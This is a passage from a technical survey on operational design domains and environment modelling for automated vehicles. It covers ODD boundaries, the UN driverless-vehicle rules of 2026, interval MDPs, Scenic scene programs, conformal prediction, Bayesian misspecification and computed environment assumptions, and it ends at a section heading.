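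If someone writing a restrictive ODD forgets a harmless condition, passengers wait unnecessarily, but if someone writing a permissive ODD forgets a dangerous one, the manufacturer has in effect promised that the shuttle can handle it. The restrictive rule is clearly better for a safety argument, but it is harder to apply than it looks.

Taken literally, a restrictive ODD would never let the shuttle leave its depot, because every real street has some feature that nobody listed, such as a pedestrian carrying a ladder. In practice, "unlisted means forbidden" has to apply to the headings of an agreed taxonomy, not to every possible description of the world. ISO 34503 has a heading for particulates, and an author who works through it has to decide about smoke or leave the heading empty, which forbids all particulates. An author who permits "particulates" as a whole also permits smoke without having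 considered it.

The restrictive rule also works only if someone or something detects the smoke. Suppose the shuttle's software checks its position, the light, the rain, the temperature and its speed. On the afternoon of the bonfire, all five are within their limits, so the software classifies the shuttle as inside its ODD. Because it doesn't check for smoke, the software has applied the permissive rule, even though the document forbids smoke.

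### Wet leaves on a hill

An ODD that gives each attribute its own permitted values has the form

ODD = A₁ × A₂ × … × A_d

where A_i is the set of values it permits for attribute i. If every attribute has a permitted value, the combination is permitted too. With two numerical attributes the ODD is a rectangle, and with more it is a box. The conditions in which a vehicle is really safe seldom form a box, and the trouble is usually in the corners.

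For the shuttle, consider fallen leaves and slopes. If v is its speed, ρ its response time, μ the friction between tyre and road, θ the angle of a downhill slope and g the acceleration due to gravity, its stopping distance is

d = vρ + v² / 2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

Suppose it responds in one second, and take μ as 0.7 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on wet leaves. These are its stopping distances from 15 km/h:

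| | Level road | 10% downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 5.4 m | 5.6 m |
| Wet leaves | 8.6 m | 13.1 m |

If the shuttle reliably detects a child 12 metres ahead, it can stop in time on the hill when the road is dry or on wet leaves when the road is level, but not on wet leaves on the hill. The ODD permits both the hill and wet leaves, so it also permits the combination.

The conditional rule about rain helps only while it is raining. At 10 km/h, the stopping distance on the leafy hill is 6.7 metres, well within the limit. When the rain stops, the shuttle is allowed to speed up again, but the leaves are still wet. A second rule that limits speed on leaf-covered slopes would close the gap, but only if someone had thought to consider that pair of attributes. Thirty attributes also form 4,060 groups of three, and the people in a review meeting are unlikely to consider them all.

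### What a machine-readable ODD can check

Most ODDs are prose documents, and test software can't read them. Several groups are developing formal languages for writing ODDs, including the standards body ASAM with its OpenODD project. Skoglund and colleagues used Pkl, a language Apple developed for writing and checking configuration files, to turn the ISO 34503 taxonomy into a template. An engineer fills in the template to produce the ODD of a particular vehicle.

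The template gives each attribute a type and, where it makes sense, a range. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the speed limit between 0 and 30. The direction of travel must be right-hand or left-hand, and because it has no default value, the engineer must choose one. The paper's example is a Swedish road with right-hand travel and a speed limit of 15. If an engineer entered a speed limit of 50 or left out the direction of travel, the software would reject the file. Pkl can also express dependencies between attributes, such as a minimum lane width wherever the ODD includes lorries.

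These checks catch mistakes and let the design team, the testers and the safety assessor work from one file instead of three documents that gradually become inconsistent. A test program can read the limits from the same file and determine whether a planned scenario is inside the ODD, outside it or on the boundary.

But the checks only compare the file with the template, not with actual road conditions. A speed limit of 15 passes because it is below 30, whether or not the shuttle can stop from that speed on wet leaves. The template stores the limit as a number without a unit, so the file also passes if one engineer means kilometres per hour and another reads it as miles per hour. If the template has no field for an attribute, leaving that attribute out produces no error.

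Default values need particular care because they can hide the fact that nobody made a decision about a safety-critical attribute. An engineer who has never thought about lane width gets 2.7 metres automatically, and the finished file looks as complete as one in which somebody measured the lanes. Defaults do save work and reduce duplication, which is why Skoglund and colleagues value them.

A program could find the leafy hill by calculating the stopping distance for every permitted combination of conditions, but it would need a model of the shuttle's brakes and sensors, which doesn't belong in an ODD.

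### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task at least within an operational design domain (ODD).

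The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each member now has to decide how much of the regulation to put into national law. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement and sets rules for authorities that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified that agreement's members of the regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

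Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, lists what a manufacturer's ODD description has to include:

- geographic limits
- road characteristics, meaning the type and condition of the road and its speed limits
- environmental conditions, including weather and lighting
- important dynamic elements, such as other road users and traffic

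The shuttle's table has an entry for nearly all of these. The manufacturer also has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The performance requirements are general. One, for example, is that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". Sidley points out that the draft contained no numerical performance limits. The evidence about wet leaves would therefore have to come from the safety case, and an assessor would have to notice if it was missing.

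The rules do not specify how to write the description. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a taxonomy for ODD descriptions among the items that the first versions did not address. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same conditions under different headings and treat unlisted conditions differently. An authority would find it hard to compare the two vehicles and even harder to notice what both manufacturers had left out.

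In its comments to the US road safety regulator, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) says the draft required the ADS to manage the limits of its ODD safely and, where necessary, move to a minimal risk condition, such as standing still at the roadside. The performance requirements in the European Commission's earlier *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also include a separate section on driving at ODD boundaries.

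Consumer Reports also wants every crash report to state whether the ADS was outside its ODD, and to include miles driven. The first would show whether crashes happen because vehicles leave their ODDs or because the ODDs' limits are set wrongly. The second is needed because a count of crashes means little without the miles driven.

Several practical questions are still open, including what should happen after a vehicle has reached its minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) describes a British paper from September on this subject. The British paper discusses when a feature should switch itself off and offers three ways of handling data recording after an ODD exit. A recorder that stopped at the ODD boundary would miss the part of the drive that investigators most need to see.

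A dispute in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to define even one entry in a list. An expert from an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the draft already had a table of animal behaviours as specific as those for pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts worried that the wider definition might oblige an ADS to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question until July. Most entries in an ODD involve a similar choice between a term that is too broad, such as "animals", and a list that is sure to leave something out, such as "dogs, deer and horses".

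### Boundaries made of named conditions

The most basic objection to ODDs is that people can only write down conditions they have thought of, so an unknown variable such as the fire hose is no easier to exclude than to model.

A geographic limit is the best answer to this. By confining the shuttle to one loop, its designers have excluded level crossings, tunnels, motorway junctions and thousands of other things without naming any of them. Engineers can then inspect the whole loop for hazards, which they can't do for a country. The limit probably improves safety more than all the other entries in the table together. But it excludes only things that stay in place. Smoke, hoses and mattresses can turn up on any loop, and a contractor can dig a trench across one overnight.

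A different reply is that an ODD can be useful without being exhaustive. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* assumes that nobody can list every scenario on a public road, so it treats the level of detail as the main decision. Descriptions should be simple enough for testers to cover, but detailed enough to include whatever could affect the hazard analysis. This is sensible, but whoever chooses the level of detail must already know which details affect the hazards. Most people would have considered the depth of water on the runway at Warsaw an unnecessary detail.

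### Boundaries that the vehicle can't sense

Even a well-chosen limit is useless if nobody can tell when the vehicle has crossed it. The shuttle can easily check its position and the time of day, but it may have no instrument that measures rain in millimetres per hour, and it can't measure the friction of a patch of leaves until its wheels are on them. If it relies on a weather station that reports every ten minutes, it can cover 2.5 kilometres, most of its loop, between reports.

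Designers can choose limits that the vehicle can measure. They could require the laser sensor to detect a roadside marker at 40 metres instead of setting a limit on rainfall. The detection requirement would also account for fog, smoke, a dirty lens and causes that nobody had listed. Designers can also set limits with a margin, so that the vehicle stops well before conditions become dangerous, or the operator can keep the shuttle in its depot when the forecast is bad. Each of these measures reduces service, and none helps much with leaves. ISO 34503 requires objective boundaries but does not cover requirements for monitoring them. A separate literature covers run-time monitors, the components that check assumptions during operation.

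Even with better sensors, the shuttle will be outside its ODD as soon as a cloudburst begins, before it can respond. It then has to find a safe place and stop there, in rain much heavier than its designers built it for. In effect the shuttle needs two domains, a small one in which it may carry passengers and a larger one in which it can at least stop safely. The fallback therefore needs an environment model that covers the larger domain, including conditions the ODD excludes. ISO recommends testing in scenarios outside the ODD to prevent misuse, but the need to stop safely after a sudden change in the weather seems at least as good a reason.

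A vehicle can't always stop at once. If the smoke reaches the shuttle on a pedestrian crossing, the shuttle should probably drive a few metres through the smoke to clear the crossing before it stops.

### From conditions to required behaviour

An ODD that lists pedestrians permits the shuttle to drive among them, but it doesn't specify whether the shuttle must wait for somebody standing at the kerb looking at a phone. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) treat this gap between conditions and behaviour as an unsolved problem in showing that automated vehicles are safe. All three work at Torc Robotics, which develops driverless lorries.

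Their proposal begins with the operational design domain (ODD), which they describe using the six layers of PEGASUS, a German research project: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They derive three domains (highways, urban streets and freight hubs) from the layers that matter most in each setting. They then list 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes, turning left across oncoming traffic and lining up with a loading bay. Eight are for highways, eight for urban streets and five for hubs.

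Each behaviour has a trigger, conditions for starting and finishing, a list of what the vehicle must detect, measures of success, and notes on how the ODD affects it. A behaviour becomes what they call a competency only when it comes with conditions and a pass mark. "Change lanes" is a behaviour. "Change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap" is close to a competency, and a tester can check it. Combining behaviours with conditions produces families of test scenarios:

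S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here b is one of the 21 behaviours, ω is a choice of values for the six layers, and ⊗ stands for putting the behaviour into those conditions.

Shinde and colleagues give the example of a lane change on a three-lane highway on a rainy night. An obstacle blocks the automated vehicle's lane, and another vehicle cuts into the lane it would move into, with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. To pass the obstacle, the automated vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, which the example raises by an illustrative 20 per cent for rain and darkness. If the usual minimum were 3 seconds, it would now be 3.6, so the vehicle would have to stay in its lane and brake. Braking is a separate behaviour on the list, so the example seems to need a formal specification of how a vehicle should switch from one behaviour to another. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published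 one.

The method would have helped with the shuttle. Combining "emergency braking" with "wet leaves" and "10 per cent downhill" gives a test with a clear result, because 13.1 metres is more than 12. The ODD alone gave no reason to run that test. However, testing 21 behaviours in 1.07 billion combinations of conditions would take more than 22 billion tests, so someone still has to suspect that wet leaves are a problem in order to choose that test. Shinde and colleagues know of no published measure of how well a set of tests covers such a space.

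Like a list of conditions, the list of behaviours can be incomplete. It includes responding to emergency vehicles under highways but not under urban streets. It omits obeying a police officer's hand signals and has no general behaviour for pulling over when the vehicle leaves its ODD, although Shinde and colleagues do point out that existing benchmarks cover fallbacks poorly. They call the list illustrative, but the paper gives no procedure for deriving the 21 behaviours from the six layers, so a reader can't use the layers to identify missing behaviours. Torc engineers have used the list as the specification for a system that selects a vehicle's path, which shows that it is practical to work with.

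Regulators are also considering behavioural competencies. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a January 2026 working paper for the UN rules, titled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". In July the US road safety regulator opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, with a proposed chapter on behavioural competencies.

Arguably, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the definition of an ADS already connects conditions to abilities. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, describes an ADS as capable of managing all driving situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD. On this reading, a manufacturer whose ODD permits pedestrians has also promised that the system will cope with whatever pedestrians can reasonably be expected to do. This promise is stronger than any list of 21 behaviours, and it covers things that nobody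 wrote down. But it can't be run as a test, and if the shuttle hits somebody in the smoke, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer should have expected a bonfire.

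## Models with ranges and probabilities in place of exact values

An ODD may permit light rain without recording how often it rains or how many more cyclists the camera misses in the rain, but an environment model must represent both. A nondeterministic model lists what may happen without saying how likely each possibility is. It needs no data, but in traffic it causes too many false alarms. A probabilistic model can assign a sudden swerve a probability of one in a million, but the verifier's result then depends on that figure, which nobody knows exactly.

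Modellers can combine the two by using probabilities and giving each one a range instead of an exact value.

### Markov decision processes with ranges

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain, like the one for TaxiNet, in which the system also chooses an action at each step. It has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward R(s, a) measures how good each step is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

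An ordinary MDP needs an exact value for every probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey the versions that don't. In an interval MDP, the modeller gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. The true probabilities can be anywhere between these bounds, as long as they add up to 1. The robust Bellman equation finds the policy that does best in the worst case:

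V(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + min_P Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) }

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The minimum selects the worst probabilities that the ranges allow, and the maximum selects the action that has the highest value under them. A program applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

If only safety matters, the rewards can be zero and V is the chance of staying safe. Suppose each step is safe with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and one unsafe step ends the run. With no steps left, V is 1. In the worst case, V is 0.95 with one step left, 0.95 × 0.95 with two, and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, with ten. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the best case, 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, so the chance of ten safe steps is between 0.60 and 0.90. A modeller who entered a single value of 0.97 would get 0.74, with no indication of the possible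 error. Over 100 steps the range is 0.006 to 0.37, which is too wide to be much use.

When a step has more than two outcomes, the program has to work out which probabilities are worst. Suppose a hospital delivery robot can take a corridor or a lift, and the corridor has these outcomes:

| Corridor | Probability | Chance of delivering from there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 |
| Blocked | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.6 |
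| Robot gets stuck | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0 |

The program first gives every outcome its lower bound. These add up to 0.76, and the program assigns the remaining 0.24 to the worst outcomes first. "Stuck" rises by 0.09 to its limit of 0.10, and "blocked" rises by the remaining 0.15 to 0.20. "Clear" stays at 0.70. The worst-case chance of delivering is 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.82.

If the lift is known to work 85 per cent of the time, the robust policy takes the lift. An ordinary MDP with best estimates of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05 for the corridor would put the chance of success there at about 0.90 and choose the corridor. Neither choice is a mistake, but the robust policy gives up some expected performance for a guarantee on the worst case.

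This calculation treats the range for each state and action as independent of the others, a property called rectangularity. This can make the calculated worst case too pessimistic. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind, and the outward leg is safe with probability x and the return leg with probability 1 − x, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance of a safe round trip is at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An interval MDP assumes the worst wind for each leg separately, so it gives a minimum of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Modellers can write the dependency into the model, but Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy then becomes NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large model.

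The worst case can also be too pessimistic when some values in a range are much more likely than others. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone whose operator has years of weather records. The records give a probability for each kind of weather, and each kind has its own MDP. The operator can then ask how likely a safe flight is on a random day. That probability depends on whether the operator sees the weather before choosing a policy or needs one policy for all kinds of weather.

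### Estimating the ranges from data

The bounds usually come from counting. If a step was safe in 97 per cent of n recorded cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around that figure:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the chance that the true probability is outside the margin. For a range of 0.95 to 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n has to be about 4,600. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

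All the ranges in a model with 1,000 such probabilities must be right at once. Dividing δ by 1,000 ensures this with 95 per cent confidence, but raises the requirement to about 13,200 cases for each probability. This gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning 95 per cent confidence that every true probability is inside its range and that the worst case the program computes is a valid lower limit. The requirement is hard to meet for rare states, since a fleet may take years to record 13,200 drives over wet leaves on a hill.

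The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same conditions in which the system will operate. More data narrow the range but do not reduce the randomness. A step that is safe 97 per cent of the time will still fail 3 per cent of the time, even if the modeller knows that probability exactly.

### Scenes written as programs

An MDP needs a list of states, which suits a robot in a corridor better than a street full of vehicles at arbitrary positions and angles. A modeller can instead write a program that generates such scenes at random. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language made for this purpose. The following program is a variation on the paper's example of a badly parked car, in the syntax of the current Scenic tutorial. It omits the first line, which loads a library of cars and roads for a particular simulator.

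```
ego = new Car
place = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of place by Range(0.2, 0.6),
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to parked) < 30
```

The first line creates the car under test, known as "ego". The program doesn't give it a position, so by default Scenic places it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from ego. The third picks an angle of 10 to 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability. The next two lines place another car 0.2 to 0.6 metres out from the kerb at that angle, and the last discards any scene where the cars are 30 metres or more apart. By default, Scenic also discards scenes where objects overlap.

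Each run produces a different scene, which a simulator turns into images. The program's six lines define a probability distribution over scenes that a reviewer can read and dispute. Writing `require[0.9]` instead of `require` would make the last condition soft, so that it must hold with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

Programs can also describe behaviour over time, such as a parked car that waits until the ego vehicle is within 15 metres and then pulls out. Early versions of Scenic treated objects as flat boxes. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, added three-dimensional shapes and a check for whether one object hides another, so a modeller can now specify a scene in which a van hides a child from the camera.

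A modeller who doesn't know how likely something is can leave its distribution unspecified. Scenic works with a testing toolkit, VerifAI, which can choose values for such parameters and use the results of earlier simulations to search for failures. A single program can therefore combine probability with nondeterminism.

One test of this approach used TaxiNet, the Boeing network that steers aircraft by camera. In slides for a tutorial, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) describe roughly 4,000 simulations of scenes from a Scenic program that varied the time, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft failed to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, as required, in 45 per cent of the simulations and left the runway in 9 per cent. Some failures depended on the time of day, and follow-up experiments traced them to the aircraft's own shadow. After the network was retrained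 on a new, equally large set of images generated with the toolkit, the aircraft strayed too far from the centre line in 17 per cent of simulations and left the runway in 0.6 per cent.

The program found real faults, but 45 per cent is not an estimate of how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport. In the version printed in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), it rains a third of the time and the aircraft is equally likely to start anywhere up to 8 metres from the centre line. These choices are sensible for finding faults, but estimating a failure rate requires scenes to be as common in the test as they are in service.

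### Dogs, cats and representative tests

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the mix of test cases matters. In its example, a classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90 per cent accuracy, and the customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
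|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would pass the classifier and the second would fail it, though both measured it correctly. They could have agreed by weighting their results:

accuracy = Σ p_i × a_i

Here p_i is the share of class i in real use and a_i is the accuracy on that class. With three dogs for every four cats, the overall accuracy is 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95, or 90.7 per cent, whichever test set the two accuracies came from.

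Pairwise testing and other combinatorial methods are useful for finding faults. However, they include rare and common combinations in about equal numbers, so they have the same flaw as the two testers if someone reads their results as a success rate.

Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured description of the kinds of thing in a domain, with their properties and relations, much like the ISO taxonomy for ODDs. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, and the extension gives each class its probability of occurring. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has probability 1/7. A tester then draws test cases at random according to these probabilities.

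A model with many attributes requires someone to supply a great many probabilities. Suppose road grip has four levels and depends on five other attributes with four values each. A full table of conditional probabilities would have 4⁵, or 1,024, rows, and adding an attribute would mean rewriting it. With Wiesbrock's method, the modeller supplies only the overall frequency of each value and a formula for each dependency, and an algorithm calculates the rest. The paper applies this method to automatic trains, modelling weather, curves, signals and level crossings.

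The overall frequency of each condition is much easier to find, but these frequencies do not show how often the most dangerous combinations occur. If it rains in 20 per cent of hours and the temperature is below freezing in 10 per cent, the two could coincide in anything from none to 10 per cent of hours. The dependency formula determines where in that range the model falls, so an assessor should examine that formula most closely.

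Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the classes. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system is equally likely to fail on any case in a class. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough statistical model is still better than none. That seems right for estimating average accuracy. For safety, a purely representative test wastes most of its runs on ordinary cases. Testers can instead run many extra cases of a rare condition and use the weighted formula to scale down their influence to match how often the condition occurs, provided they know that frequency.

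### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the need to write down a distribution. It takes a predictor that already exists, such as a network that forecasts where pedestrians will be in two seconds, and uses its past errors to draw a region around each new forecast. For 90 per cent coverage, the steps are:

1. Collect recorded cases that played no part in training the predictor, say 99 of them.
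2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which measures how wrong the forecast was. Here it is the distance in metres between the forecast and the person's true position.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast, and keep the car out of it.

In general, with K cases and a permitted failure rate δ, the threshold C is the score in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee is

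P(new score ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

This follows from ranking the new case's score together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) explains that this works for any fixed predictor and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The circles are larger when the predictor is poor.

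The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the others is called exchangeability, and it requires every order of the 100 cases to be equally probable. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition, but cases recorded in summer and a new one in winter generally don't.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 per cent is an average. If a tenth of drives are at night, the circles could contain the pedestrian 95 per cent of the time by day and only 45 per cent at night, and the average would still be 90.

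A car also needs its forecasts to hold at many moments during a drive. If each of 20 moments has its own 90 per cent circle and the errors are independent, all 20 circles would contain the actual positions in only 12 per cent of drives. The usual remedy is to scale the errors so that distant forecasts don't dominate, then score each recorded drive by its largest scaled error, so that one threshold covers the whole drive.

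*JEPA-Shield* (2026), which applies this to robot motion, also points out that the guarantee covers a typical plan but not necessarily the one a planner selects after comparing many. The selected plan may look safest because the predictor underestimated its risk.

### Planning when the traffic changes

If pedestrians start to move differently, a threshold of 0.8 metres may no longer cover 90 per cent of them. Robust conformal prediction adds a margin to the threshold. For example, if the change can't increase any error by more than 0.3 metres, a threshold of 1.1 metres restores the 90 per cent guarantee. However, it is hard to find out how large the change could be.

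Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the margin by adapting to conditions during the drive. They assume that some measurable quantity, such as traffic density, captures how conditions change. They train a diffusion model, the type of network used in image generators, to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that quantity. The vehicle measures the current value, generates hundreds of matching errors, and calculates its threshold from them. It then adds a margin for the difference between generated and real errors.

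The researchers tested this in a simulator with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They measured how fast the obstacles moved sideways. Ten environments differed from the original by increasing amounts; the researchers used five to train the generator and kept the other five unseen. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

When the threshold came only from the original environment, a vehicle that planned its whole route at the start often broke the safety requirement. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, but the regions still missed the obstacles more often than they should have. With the generated errors and the added margin, the regions met the target coverage in all ten environments, and the vehicle was almost perfectly safe.

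This is a useful advance over a fixed threshold, but the test was easy because two simulated obstacles changed in one way, and the researchers had chosen a quantity that measured that change. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions or from similar conditions seen before. Planning was also slow, taking up to half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, while the simulation advanced every eighth of a second.

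Their method doesn't cover changes that the vehicle itself causes, which they leave for future work. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses a version of that problem. After each update to the vehicle's policy, its method enlarges the threshold according to how strongly people's movements depend on what the vehicle does. The paper also gives conditions under which the updates and thresholds converge. A developer would still have to show that real drivers and pedestrians meet those conditions.

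### How a model becomes sure of a wrong answer

All these methods quantify uncertainty about things the model contains. A model is misspecified when the behaviours or distributions it permits don't include the true one, often because a variable is missing.

Suppose a car's software estimates how often its camera misses pedestrians. Its model has one variable, the state of the lens. A clean lens misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and a dirty one misses 10 per cent. The lens is in fact clean, but low sun, which the model leaves out, causes extra misses, and the true rate is 3 per cent. The software starts with even odds and updates them with Bayes' rule. Each miss makes "dirty" ten times more likely relative to "clean", and each detection makes "clean" 1.1 times more likely (0.99/0.90). If the misses arrive at exactly the true rate, the odds develop like this:

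| Pedestrians | Misses | Odds that the miss rate is 1% and not 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10 to 1 |
| 200 | 6 | 107 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 14 billion to 1 |

Bayes' rule compares only the miss rates in the model, which are 1 per cent for a clean lens and 10 per cent for a dirty one. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the record after 1,000 pedestrians fits 1 per cent better than 10, so the software becomes practically certain of a miss rate that is a third of the real one. If the sun raised the true rate to 5 per cent, the software would become just as certain that the lens was dirty, even though it was clean.

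*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the general result that, under standard conditions, the estimate settles on the option closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The stated uncertainty around that estimate is no longer reliable, and collecting more data generally doesn't help. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that when two wrong options are equally close to the truth, the software can still assign a very high probability to one of them. In the camera example, the two options would be equally close at a true rate of about 4 per cent.

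One partial remedy is to give each observation less weight by raising its probability to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the odds after 1,000 pedestrians would be about 119,000 to 1 instead of 14 billion to 1, so the software would be less overconfident but still wrong.

Replacing the two options with a range doesn't restore the missing variable either. Thirty misses in 1,000 give a Hoeffding range of 0 to 7.3 per cent, which includes the true average of 3 per cent. But if the sun is low in 4 per cent of encounters and the camera then misses half the pedestrians, the miss rate at those moments is 50 per cent. More data would only narrow the range around 3 per cent. Conformal prediction comes closest to an exception, because its guarantee holds even if the predictor leaves out the sun, as long as low sun is as common in the recorded cases as on the road. But that guarantee is also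 an average, and it fails if the car moves to a city where low sun is more common.

A better defence is to test whether the favoured option fits the data at all. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that statisticians need such checks from outside Bayes' rule because their models are always wrong to some degree. A miss rate of 1 per cent predicts about 10 misses in 1,000, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million, so an engineer who saw that many would know that something was missing from the model, though not what. The check works because low sun has already affected the recorded data. If the fleet has never met a fire hose, its record contains nothing that could contradict a model that leaves fire hoses out.

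## Computing the assumptions a design depends on

Most of the methods described so far start by describing the environment, but Seshia proposes starting with the system. Designers know a car's controller, brakes and sensors much better than they know the street, so a program could analyse the car and work out what must be true of the street for the car to be safe. He calls this introspective environment modelling. It produces a list of assumptions about the environment instead of a full model, and the car can check them as it drives.

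### Five cars in the slow lane

Seshia works this out for the slow line of traffic described earlier. The automated car is in the left lane, travelling at 20 metres per second with nothing ahead of it, and the five slower cars, A to E, are in the right lane. The automated car's strategy is to drive straight on, and to brake to a stop if something moves into its path. To find out what the five cars must not do, the reasoning goes like this:

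1. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop. C, D and E are further ahead than that, so it can stop before reaching them however suddenly they pull out. They need no limit.
2. A and B are within the 40 metres. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2, so two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes have 1 metre between their sides. A or B has to move 1 metre sideways to cause a collision.
3. Seshia gives the automated car 2 seconds to stop. B can't cross the gap in that time if its sideways speed is below 1/2 = 0.5 metres per second.
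4. A is closer, so it has less time to get in the way. Seshia sets its limit at 1 metre per second. He doesn't give the cars' positions, but this limit fits a car that the automated car will pass in about 1 second.

The assumption is therefore

G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 and v_B < 0.5)

Here v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of A and B in metres per second, and Δ is the time until the next sensor reading, a few milliseconds. The car has to evaluate the conditions again at every reading.

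The 2 seconds don't match the 40-metre stopping distance. A car that brakes evenly from 20 metres per second averages 10, so it takes 4 seconds to stop in that distance. It would cover 40 metres in 2 seconds only without braking, so the limits suit a car that drives past A and B at full speed. If the car were already braking, another car near the end of the 40 metres would have almost 4 seconds to drift across, and its limit would fall to nearly 0.25 metres per second. The slip doesn't affect the idea. Seshia wants a program to work out the assumptions because doing so by hand is tedious even in a small example, and the slip supports his point.

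The 40-metre stopping distance is also an assumption. Seshia's range goes up to 48 metres, and on a road slippery enough for that, C might be close enough to matter, but the computed assumption sets no limit on C. The analysis finds what the design depends on only as far as the model of the car, including the grip of its tyres, is accurate.

### The formal problem

In general, the problem starts with a system S, a sensor model Σ and a specification Φ. The task is to find an assumption Ψ such that, in every environment consistent with Σ,

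S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ

Ψ may refer only to the system's own state, sensor readings and outputs, so it needs no variable for a fire hose. It can still cover the hose through an assumption about the laser's readings, but only if the laser returns a reading from the hose.

Many useless assumptions solve the problem as stated. "False", which no environment can satisfy, is one of them, because it makes the implication true whatever the car does. Seshia therefore asks for the weakest assumption, meaning the one that permits the most behaviour by the environment. But the specification itself is also a solution, since a car that assumes it will never hit anything is safe under that assumption, and the assumption fails only at the moment of the crash. Two further demands rule out such answers:

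- The car must be able to check Ψ cheaply while driving. The time and memory needed should grow more slowly than the length of the drive, and ideally not at all. The lane-change assumption takes two comparisons per reading.
- Ψ must fail well before Φ does, so that the car has time to respond, for example by switching to a fallback.

### A game against the environment

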